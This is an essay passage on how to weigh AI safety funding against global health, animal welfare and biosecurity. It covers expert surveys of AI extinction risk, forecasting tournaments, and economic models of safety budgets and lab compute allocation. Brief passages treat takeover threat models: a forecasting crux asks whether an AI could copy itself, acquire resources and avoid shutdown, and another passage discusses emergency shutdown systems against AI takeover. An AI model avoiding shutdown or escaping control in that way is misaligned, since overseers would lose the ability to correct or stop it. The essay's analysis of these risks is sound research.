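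An extra donation may also do less good than the average one. GiveWell gives the example of a charity that can save 200 lives by spending its first $1 million in the areas with the most malaria, and 250 more with the next $2 million. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000. At that price, the threshold for safety work falls to about 1.6 in a million.

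The difficulty of reaching 2.5 in a million depends on how large the risk is to begin with:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Share of the risk that $100 million must remove |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 0.005% |
| 0.38% | 0.07% |
| 1 in a million | More than all of it |

Except in the last row, these shares look small, but a small share is not necessarily easy to achieve.

The two career estimates give a rough range for what $100 million of safety work could achieve. If a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year, including computing power, that sum pays for about 140 careers of 3.6 years, the length the student assumed. On the student's sceptical figures, those careers would reduce the risk by two to three in a million, about the same as the threshold. On the optimistic figures, 140 more workers would reduce it by about 5,800 in a million and save over 2,000 times as many lives as the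 health programmes. Correcting the student's error would lift the sceptical result well above the threshold. But both estimates rest on guesses about how much safety research achieves, so they can't show that safety work passes the test.

Nobody can check such a figure by observation, because a reduction of 2.5 in a million would change the outcome only once in 400,000 cases. A donor to global health can be fairly confident of saving thousands of people, while a donor to safety will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. The two donations have equal expected value, but a donor who wants to be reasonably sure of helping someone has a reason to choose global health.

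Indirect evidence could still support the figure. The best evidence would be a safety method that AI companies adopted, that they would otherwise have developed much later, and that kept working as models became more capable. Records of the method catching dangerous failures before anyone was harmed would strengthen the case. The figure would look too high if companies would soon have found the same methods anyway, or if methods that worked on today's models failed on stronger ones.

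The available evidence is mostly about the growth of the field. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, increased its grants for technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2019 it made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS started with five fellows and now takes around 100 in each cohort, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. These figures show that money can produce safety researchers, but they don't measure how much safer the researchers' work makes AI. At $5,000 per life, the $157 million could have saved about 31,000 lives, so it had to reduce the risk by about 3.9 in a million to do as much good.

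### Animals and pandemics

There are far more farm animals than people whom health charities can reach. Coefficient Giving estimates that its grants have improved the lives of over three billion farm animals, largely by persuading companies to raise standards in their supply chains. It projects that the reforms will help another ten billion over the next ten years if they stay in place. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a promise to stop using cages. How much better an animal's life has become is harder to judge, and Coefficient Giving's totals count slight and large improvements equally.

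The bigger disagreement is about values. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* argues that work against factory farming could seem vastly more cost-effective than global health to someone who gives animal suffering even a little weight. The same work looks worthless to someone who gives that suffering no weight. More data about hens can't settle this, and a comparison that counts only human lives leaves animals out.

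Biosecurity means protecting people from dangerous pathogens, whether natural or engineered. Coefficient Giving's plan for preventing an engineered catastrophe has four parts: reusable respirators and other protective equipment, buildings that limit the spread of infection, systems that detect unfamiliar pathogens, and medical treatments that are quick to develop. It also works to reduce the risk from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might not recognise these bacteria.

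As with AI safety, nobody can count the catastrophes that biosecurity prevents. But engineers can test how well a respirator filters air, and the same respirator would help in an ordinary influenza pandemic or against a pathogen designed with the help of AI. Biosecurity is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who worries about extinction but doubts forecasts about AI, although its value still depends on uncertain forecasts about pandemics.

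All of these causes also have long-run side effects that nobody can trace, so leaving AI doesn't remove the problem of judging an action by its distant consequences.

### How advanced AI changes the value of other work

The benefits of a health or poverty programme may not depend on AI this year, but benefits that arrive decades from now do. An AI catastrophe could kill the people the programme was meant to help. Rapid progress could make them so rich that they no longer needed it. If the chance that one or the other happens is *h* each year, a benefit due in year *t* keeps this share of its value:

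$$(1-h)^t$$

| Yearly chance that AI cancels the benefit | Due in 2 years | Due in 20 years | Due in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 67% | 45% |
| 5% | 90% | 36% | 13% |
| 10% | 81% | 12% | 1% |

A constant yearly chance is a simplification, but it shows why timing matters. Pain relief does all its good immediately, while treating children for parasitic worms may raise their incomes when they grow up. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, a forum post about global health, suggests that people who expect AI to go well should be much less enthusiastic about deworming.

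A bed net that saves a child's life prevents a death within a few years, but most of the years of life it saves come later. If a catastrophe killed everyone 20 years later, a child who might otherwise have lived another 60 years would still have gained 20. If AI instead brought wealth and better medicine, the child would be alive to enjoy them. A catastrophe reduces the value of saving a life, but rapid progress may increase it. A programme that only raises future incomes loses value in both cases.

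Most estimates of cost-effectiveness take little account of this. GiveWell discounts future benefits by 4% a year. Joshi, who reviewed that rate, tentatively recommended 4.8%, mainly to allow for catastrophic risks. That change would lower the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by about 15%. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) preferred 4.3% but noted enormous uncertainty about the inputs. Both changes are modest, and someone who expects AI to transform the economy within ten years should discount benefits due in 2050 much more heavily.

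Shorter timelines also give donors a reason to spend sooner. In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines* (2025), a biologist reasons that if superintelligence goes badly, nobody will be around to help in 2040, and that if it goes well, nobody will need much help. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its planned funding for GiveWell's recommendations that year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the funder did so mainly because it expects more money for global health in later years, partly from assets whose value could still fall. AI was a secondary reason, because if it makes the world massively richer, poor countries may need less help later, so a fixed budget does more good now.

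Some slow projects keep their value even if AI advances quickly. If AI discovers new treatments quickly, clinical trials and government approval may become the main causes of delay, and countries without the necessary staff and laboratories could wait longest. Training staff and building laboratories takes years, so a funder who expects rapid medical progress should start early. In June 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $10–30 million for work that prepares global health and poor countries' economies for such changes.

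AI timelines change very little for many workers. An employee of the Against Malaria Foundation writes in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* that timelines don't matter to the daily work of making net distributions more efficient. Children need nets this year on any timeline. But someone convinced that transformative AI is only a few years away has to compare that job with work on the AI transition, since the chance to do that work may be brief.

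### Splitting money among causes

A *worldview*, as Coefficient Giving uses the term, is a set of assumptions about what matters morally and how to bring about change. *Worldview diversification* means dividing resources among several worldviews because the funder finds each plausible and doubts that any one is clearly best. Coefficient Giving describes four:

- *Global health and wellbeing* favours measurable improvements in people's lives, often those of the very poor.
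- *Global catastrophic risk* concentrates on preventing rare events that could cause extraordinary harm.
- *Scientific and technological progress* seeks discoveries and innovations that build on one another.
- *The animal-inclusive worldview* extends moral concern to animals.

Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, gave away over $1 billion in 2025. But its largest grant ever, which it announced in 2026, pays for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It contributed $212 million of the $276 million total, and GiveWell paid the rest.

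One argument for splitting money between causes is that the best opportunities in each run out. Suppose one cause does ten units of good per dollar and another does eight. If the first falls below eight after $300 million, a funder with $1 billion should then start giving to the second. Returns also diminish within global health. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered only grants that it expected to do at least eight times as much good as its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to people in extreme poverty. Because it expected more funding in 2026, GiveWell lowered the minimum to six times.

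Coefficient Giving is more persuaded by the argument that some values have no common scale, so nobody can calculate how many hens' lives are worth one child's. It therefore allocates money largely according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard. It admits this view is controversial. A funder who thinks values can be compared, even roughly, would put more money where the expected value is highest.

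Coefficient Giving also presents an argument against its own policy of spreading its money. Investors may diversify to avoid ruin, but philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. A funder who wants to do as much good as possible can therefore take larger risks, and may do less good by spreading money too widely.

This objection is stronger for a small donor. Someone with $1,000 can't exhaust the best opportunities in any cause, so in the example above they should give it all where it does ten units of good per dollar. Coefficient Giving agrees that concentrating on one area can make sense for smaller donors. Its doubts about comparing values apply to donors of any size, but a small donor can leave it to others to spread money across causes. Even splitting the $1,000 equally would lose only a tenth of the good it could do.

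Large funders can also undo a small donor's choices. If someone gives $50 for vitamin A to a programme that GiveWell had planned to fund fully, GiveWell can spend $50 of its own money on nets instead, so the donor has in effect paid for nets. This is one reason to look for causes that large funders overlook. The forum post *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* raises the related worry that when one organisation controls most of the money, a mistake in its methods could spread through the whole field. Donors who reason independently offer some protection against that.

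People lose more by splitting a career between causes than by splitting a donation, because skills take years to build. A malaria researcher who spends half of each week on AI alignment may become expert in neither. Someone unsure which cause is best can choose one field and still donate to another. A background in public health can also lead to work on pandemics.

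## How far the probabilities are known

Comparing mosquito nets with AI safety research requires some idea of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Published estimates range from below 1% to about 50%. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

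### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its latest results, published in September 2026, are based on answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

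In the main question, which set no deadline, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, but the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave much higher figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

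*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers answered the same question. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so the median doubled in a year while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds.

Wording can have as large an effect. In the 2022 survey, introduced in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), the median probability was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and 10% for the same outcome caused by people failing to control AI. The general risk includes the loss of control, so it cannot be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result is a reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and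 10%. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the share of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

The wording of a question has a much larger effect on forecasts of dates. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

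The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%. In the latest survey, 51% of those who answered gave 10% or more. In the most extreme case, where everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered below 10%, that share would fall to about 5% of those invited. There may also be a bias in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work.

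Some people at those companies are very worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. He was one of 12 current and former employees interviewed. The interviewers recruited people through their own contacts and acknowledge that the group is not representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much such selection can matter. Before a talk at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question as the AI researchers, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

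Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to take it seriously. Portfolio reports that in another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. The two surveys' results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about existing problems.

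*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, when asked the survey question, gave a figure similar to the one researchers gave. The models learned from human writing, which may have included reports of these surveys, so their answers add little independent evidence.

### Forecasts by specialists and superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but few have practised forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore recruited both specialists and superforecasters for a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The 169 participants debated in teams and competed for prizes. The estimates of AI extinction risk quoted earlier, 3% from the median specialist and 0.38% from the median superforecaster, come from this tournament. The organisers had hoped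 that discussion would bring the two groups' estimates closer, but in most risk categories it did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

In May and June 2026 the institute asked a new panel about a less extreme event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it is at least as good as the best people at mental and physical tasks.

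| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people killed by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of people killed by 2100 | 10% |

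Averaging these figures would make little sense because they describe different events. For example, a plague that killed a billion people would count in the last two rows but not as extinction, while a peaceful and permanent loss of human control would count only in the first two rows.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's early forecasts, about half the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts disagreed even about mathematical questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

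### A debate that changed few minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants formed two groups, one of specialists worried about AI and one mainly of sceptical superforecasters. They looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. Each question had to have an answer by 2030. One question was whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

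*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 of 20% in a group worried about AI and 0.12% in a group of sceptics. Neither group moved much towards the other during the collaboration. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes, the questions underlying the disagreement, would on average narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

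The journalist Dylan Matthews argues that a lack of information cannot explain the gap between the sceptics and the worried group, because the participants had studied extensive evidence and many opposing arguments. Most of the disagreement concerned the decades after 2030, including how soon AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity. The groups also had different standards of proof. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before predicting a disaster unlike any in history, while the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments.

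The two groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader range of harms. The worried group put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' low figure for 2100 therefore didn't mean they expected AI to be harmless. If they are right about the timing, some safety work can wait until researchers know more about the systems they need to control.

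### The record of past forecasts

A weather forecaster who often gives a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about a tenth of those days. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave no one to check them. Researchers can only check the same forecasters' predictions about nearer events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Participants greatly underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four tests, and specialists 24.6%. One of these results was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and specialists 8.6%. More recent forecasts may also be too low. In *What Experts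 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute writes that benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

The participants did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but machines captured only 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

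The specialists made smaller errors about AI, which is a weak reason to give their views on AI risk somewhat more weight. It is weak because participants who forecast well in the short run were as worried about long-run risks as the others.

Becoming more confident that AI progress will be rapid raises the estimated risk by a smaller amount. Someone who accepts the 2026 panel's median risk estimates of 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and treats these as the only two cases, would put the risk at 3.6% if they gave rapid progress a 20% chance and at 6.8% if they gave it a 60% chance. Even a large mistake about the chance of rapid progress would leave this person's estimate in single figures.

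### The missing estimates of dystopia and great benefit

Most of these questions are about death or the loss of human control. Choosing between safety, speed and better futures also requires probabilities for dystopia and for very good futures, and few studies cover either.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), four groups of experts gave about a one in three chance that human-level AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That figure combines dystopia and extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, asked separately about concentrated power and about inequality and unemployment. The experts gave each more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, even with practical safeguards. But "catastrophic" included events that killed a million people or cost $100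 billion, and humanity could recover from those.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Such a change might be hard to reverse, but an authoritarian state can become a democracy again, so the forecast isn't the probability of a permanent dictatorship.

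Estimates of benefit are just as incomplete. In the 2023 survey, 59% of the researchers who expected more harm than good still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the institute's panel has also forecast particular benefits of rapid progress, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

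On Bostrom's simple formula, a gain of ten years would justify at most a 20% risk of death, not 97%. The panel's figure doesn't refute his, because the panel was not forecasting the effects of superintelligence. But far fewer people have tried to estimate the chance of a very long life than the chance of catastrophe.

### When the level of risk changes the choice

A higher risk makes safety work more valuable only if the work can reduce a higher risk by more. Two simple models make different assumptions about this. One uses *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the natural logarithm of this number is its *log-odds*. If a project lowers the log-odds by a small fixed amount δ, the fall in the risk is about:

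$$\Delta p \approx \delta\,p(1-p)$$

A project achieves the most when the probability *p* is 50%, where *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. At 5% and at 95%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0475, so the same project achieves about a fifth as much.

The other model assumes that a project removes a fixed share *k* of whatever risk there is:

$$\Delta p = k\,p$$

The table compares two imaginary projects that are equally effective when the risk is 50%.

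| Starting risk | Fall if log-odds drop by 0.1 | Fall if 5% of the risk disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.036 points | 0.019 points |
| 5% | 0.45 points | 0.25 points |
| 10% | 0.86 points | 0.50 points |
| 50% | 2.50 points | 2.50 points |
| 95% | 0.50 points | 4.75 points |

When *p* is below about 10%, the two models behave alike, because 1 − *p* is close to 1 and doubling the risk nearly doubles the effect of either project. Most medians from the surveys and tournaments are in this range. The choice of model matters most to people who think catastrophe is likely.

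The log-odds model suits work that adds a little to a large shared effort of unknown difficulty, as most alignment research does. If the risk is 5%, other researchers will probably succeed without the extra help, and if it is 95%, the problem is probably too hard for a little more work to solve. A campaign for an AI treaty is similar, because a few more supporters matter most when the vote is close.

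It is reasonable to assume that a safeguard removes a fixed share of the risk if it is a last resort that works even when everything else has failed. If an emergency shutdown system would stop one in 20 of the AI takeovers that got past every other defence, it would cut a 10% risk to 9.5% and a 90% risk to 85.5%, a 5% reduction in both cases.

Closing one of several routes to disaster is an intermediate case between the models of risk. If the theft of AI models accounts for a twentieth of a small total risk, perfect security against theft removes about that share. When the total risk is very high, perfect security achieves less, because another route would probably lead to catastrophe anyway.

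Uncertainty about the risk also affects the models' results differently. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, or very hard, with a 95% risk, so that their overall credence in catastrophe is 50%. A safeguard that removes 5% of the risk in either case lowers that credence by 2.5 points, the same as if the risk were known to be 50%. Research that lowers the log-odds by 0.1 in either case lowers it by only about 0.5 points, compared with about 2.5 if the risk were known to be 50%, because the research would rarely determine whether a catastrophe happens when alignment is either easy or very hard.

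The choice between safety and global health can depend on the level of risk. In the earlier comparison, safety work and GiveWell's programmes saved the same number of lives if the risk was 5% and $100 million of safety work removed 0.005% of that risk. If the work removes the same share of a 10% risk, it saves twice as many lives as the programmes. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the programmes save about 13 times as many lives as safety work. If safety work instead shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by a fixed amount, with the same effect at 5%, global health is also the better choice when the risk is above 95%, unless the catastrophe would come too soon for the people saved by the programmes to gain much.

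The choice between safety and speed can depend on a much smaller difference. If a year of research removes a tenth of the risk and only people alive now count, an hour of extra research is worth an hour's delay when the risk is above about 8%. The median researcher's estimate was below that level in the 2023 survey and above it in the next one, although the mean rose by only about two percentage points.

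## How much to spend on safety when its productivity is unknown

The best safety budget depends on the size of the risk and on the productivity of safety work, meaning how much risk each extra dollar, chip or month removes. Surveys give a rough idea of the risk, but nobody has measured the productivity, so economists have worked out how the best budget changes with it.

### What a society should spend

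*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease threatened to kill about 0.3% of people, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. Many experts think advanced AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

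This would be the value of complete protection, but money may buy much less. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. After some years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ, which falls as *x* rises. If it doesn't happen, the rest of their lives is worth *V*. They should spend more on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption:

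$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,V$$

Here *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little more consumption, and −δ′(*x*) is the fall in risk from a little more safety spending. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing them by *u*′(*c*)*c* gives Jones's condition:

$$\frac{x}{c} = \eta\times\delta\times\frac{V}{u'(c)\,c}$$

The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the responsiveness of risk to spending, times the risk, times the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The responsiveness, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Americans each consume about $56,000 per year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

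For a cautious lower bound, Jones assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of itself, and that the risk is 1%:

$$0.01\times 1\%\times 180 = 1.8\%$$

For the United States, that is roughly $500 billion a year. At the assumed responsiveness, doubling the spending would remove only about 0.7% of the risk, while the student's sceptical career estimate assumed 5%.

The baseline of Jones's full model assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At that level of spending, η is 0.275, or 27 times the figure in the lower bound. This difference more than explains the gap between the two answers.

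| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people equal in number to today's also count | 29.5% |

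As safety spending becomes more productive, the best safety budget rises from 7.2% to 15.8% and then falls to 12.5%. It falls because people can then get the protection they need for less money.

The best budget can also be zero. With Jones's baseline figures, removing all the removable risk would be worth about 0.6 years of GDP. He multiplies this by the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (0.5) and by the years of spending (10), which gives 3. Spending is worthwhile when the result is above 1. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the result would be 0.6, and people should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if the total risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

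Jones ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2% and a removable share between 0% and 100%. The best safety budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best budget was zero in only 12.8% of the runs.

In each run, people know how productive safety spending is before they choose, but a real society has to choose without knowing this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that spending works as in the baseline and a 50% chance that it achieves nothing. Each dollar then does half as much good in expectation, exactly as if the risk were 0.5%, so the best budget is 8.3% of GDP. Doubt about productivity is therefore a reason to spend less than the baseline's 15.8%, but on Jones's formula it justifies spending nothing only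 if the chance that spending works is below about 24%.

### What safety work receives now

Actual spending is far below all of these figures except zero. In 2025, Coefficient Giving granted $157 million for technical safety research, about 0.0005% of American GDP.

Companies probably spend more, but they publish little about it. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that the company called the figure conservative because it classified work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would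 expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Even if all of that had paid for research, 6% of it would be about $330 million, or $1.3 billion a year. Ten companies spending that much would spend $13 billion a year, less than 3% of Jones's lower bound for the United States. This excludes salaries, which would have to be enormous to close the gap.

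Some have promised or proposed a much larger share. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. The following year, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

The case for spending more than we do now is much stronger than the case for any particular amount. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by just 0.3 in a million. On the student's sceptical figures, $100 million would lower it by two to three in a million. But nobody knows whether a field that now receives a few billion dollars at most could use $500 billion well.

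Jones doesn't specify what the money in the model buys. Most of the cost of Covid precautions was lost economic activity, and slowing AI down would also count as safety spending if it left people with less to consume. For a laboratory, safety may mean releasing a product later or giving customers a worse service.

### Proposals for slowing the leading laboratories

Amodei wants researchers to use the year or two that slower progress could give them to work on alignment, testing and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model).

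The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published four options for slowing the leading American companies in August 2026. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, summarises them:

- *A pause.* Companies temporarily stop improving their best models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- *Minimum shares.* In the project's example, at least 70% of computing power serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research.
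- *Older research tools.* Companies may use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research.
- *A limit on risk.* Outside assessors estimate the danger, and no company may create more than, for example, a 1% existential risk per month.

The project also gave a worked example. It begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI is better than top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the chance of losing control of AI during those months is 75%. That chance would be about 40% if outside assessors limited each company's risk. If the leader stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

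These figures are judgments, and 75% is far above the medians from surveys of AI researchers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, based two mathematical models on them, each presented in a November 2026 working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the text, and reports having checked all of its output. The papers are best read as showing what follows if the AI Futures Project is right.

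### How safety knowledge lowers the danger

In both models, a laboratory starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that makes every later model less dangerous:

$$\text{monthly hazard}=(\text{state risk}+\text{step risk})\times e^{-S}$$

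The *monthly hazard* is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month, if none has happened yet. State risk comes from running the current model for another month, and step risk comes from building a stronger one.

With 5% of computing power in safety research, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, and each month of work removes 8.3% of all later hazard. At that share, half the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and giving safety all the computing power makes it 2.74 times as fast.

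The productivity of 0.086 is based on the AI Futures Project's forecast, not on any study of safety research. Gan chose the number so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Twelve months of learning multiply the later hazard by e<sup>−12 × 0.086</sup>, or 0.36, which is about the reduction needed. The productivity is therefore wrong if the forecast of 40% is wrong.

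*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares ways to spread safety research over the 18 months while holding customers' loss at 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get. If safety research takes a constant 14.8% of computing power, the risk falls from 75% to 57.7%. If it takes more than a third at the start and drops back to 5% by the time capabilities are halfway to the endpoint, the risk falls to 51%. Early work is better because nearly all the danger is still ahead, and because customers lose less while models are weak and computing power is scarce. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

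These results assume that safety research is as productive as the forecast implies. The next table shows the outcomes of a constant 14.5% safety share if that assumption is wrong.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk with more safety research |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half of the baseline | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
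| 1.5 times the baseline | 51.1% | 30.7% |

The risk at full speed also changes, because even the original 5% achieves less when research is unproductive, but the best constant split hardly changes. When safety work doesn't also speed up capabilities, the split chosen by minimax regret (which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice) leaves the risk within 0.15 percentage points of what a laboratory could achieve if it knew how productive safety research was. A laboratory can therefore divide its computing power sensibly without that knowledge, but it can't know how much danger will remain.

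### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Extra computing power for safety must come from customers or from capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays new models, and that delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In Gan's baseline, each unit taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than a unit taken from customers.

The delay also has a drawback. At the end of the 18 months, the laboratory no longer needs its capability research, which frees half of its computing power. If customers can use all of this at once, their share rises from 45% to 95%. Every month of delay then does a lot of harm, and it is better to take the computing power from customers at the start. If customers can't use it, perhaps because the chips suit training better than serving users, their share stays at 45%. Delay then does little harm, and the computing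 power should come from capability research. The two sources are equally good if customers would receive 63.5% after the 18 months.

The turning point depends heavily on how computing power is split at the start. If capability research already takes more than 64% of it, the extra computing power for safety should come from that research, however much customers can use, because a small cut slows the research very little. In documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic reported that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from this that Anthropic should take extra computing power for safety from capability research. However, the remaining spending, at least 73%, also covers free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the share for research could be below 64%.

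Taking a little computing power from customers does them little harm, but each further cut hurts more. Once they have given up about 30% of their services, it is better to take computing power from capability research, even if customers could use all the computing power that this research would later free. Gan also has to assume how quickly extra services lose value for customers, and other plausible assumptions reverse the answer. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a laboratory should measure than for deciding where to take computing power from.

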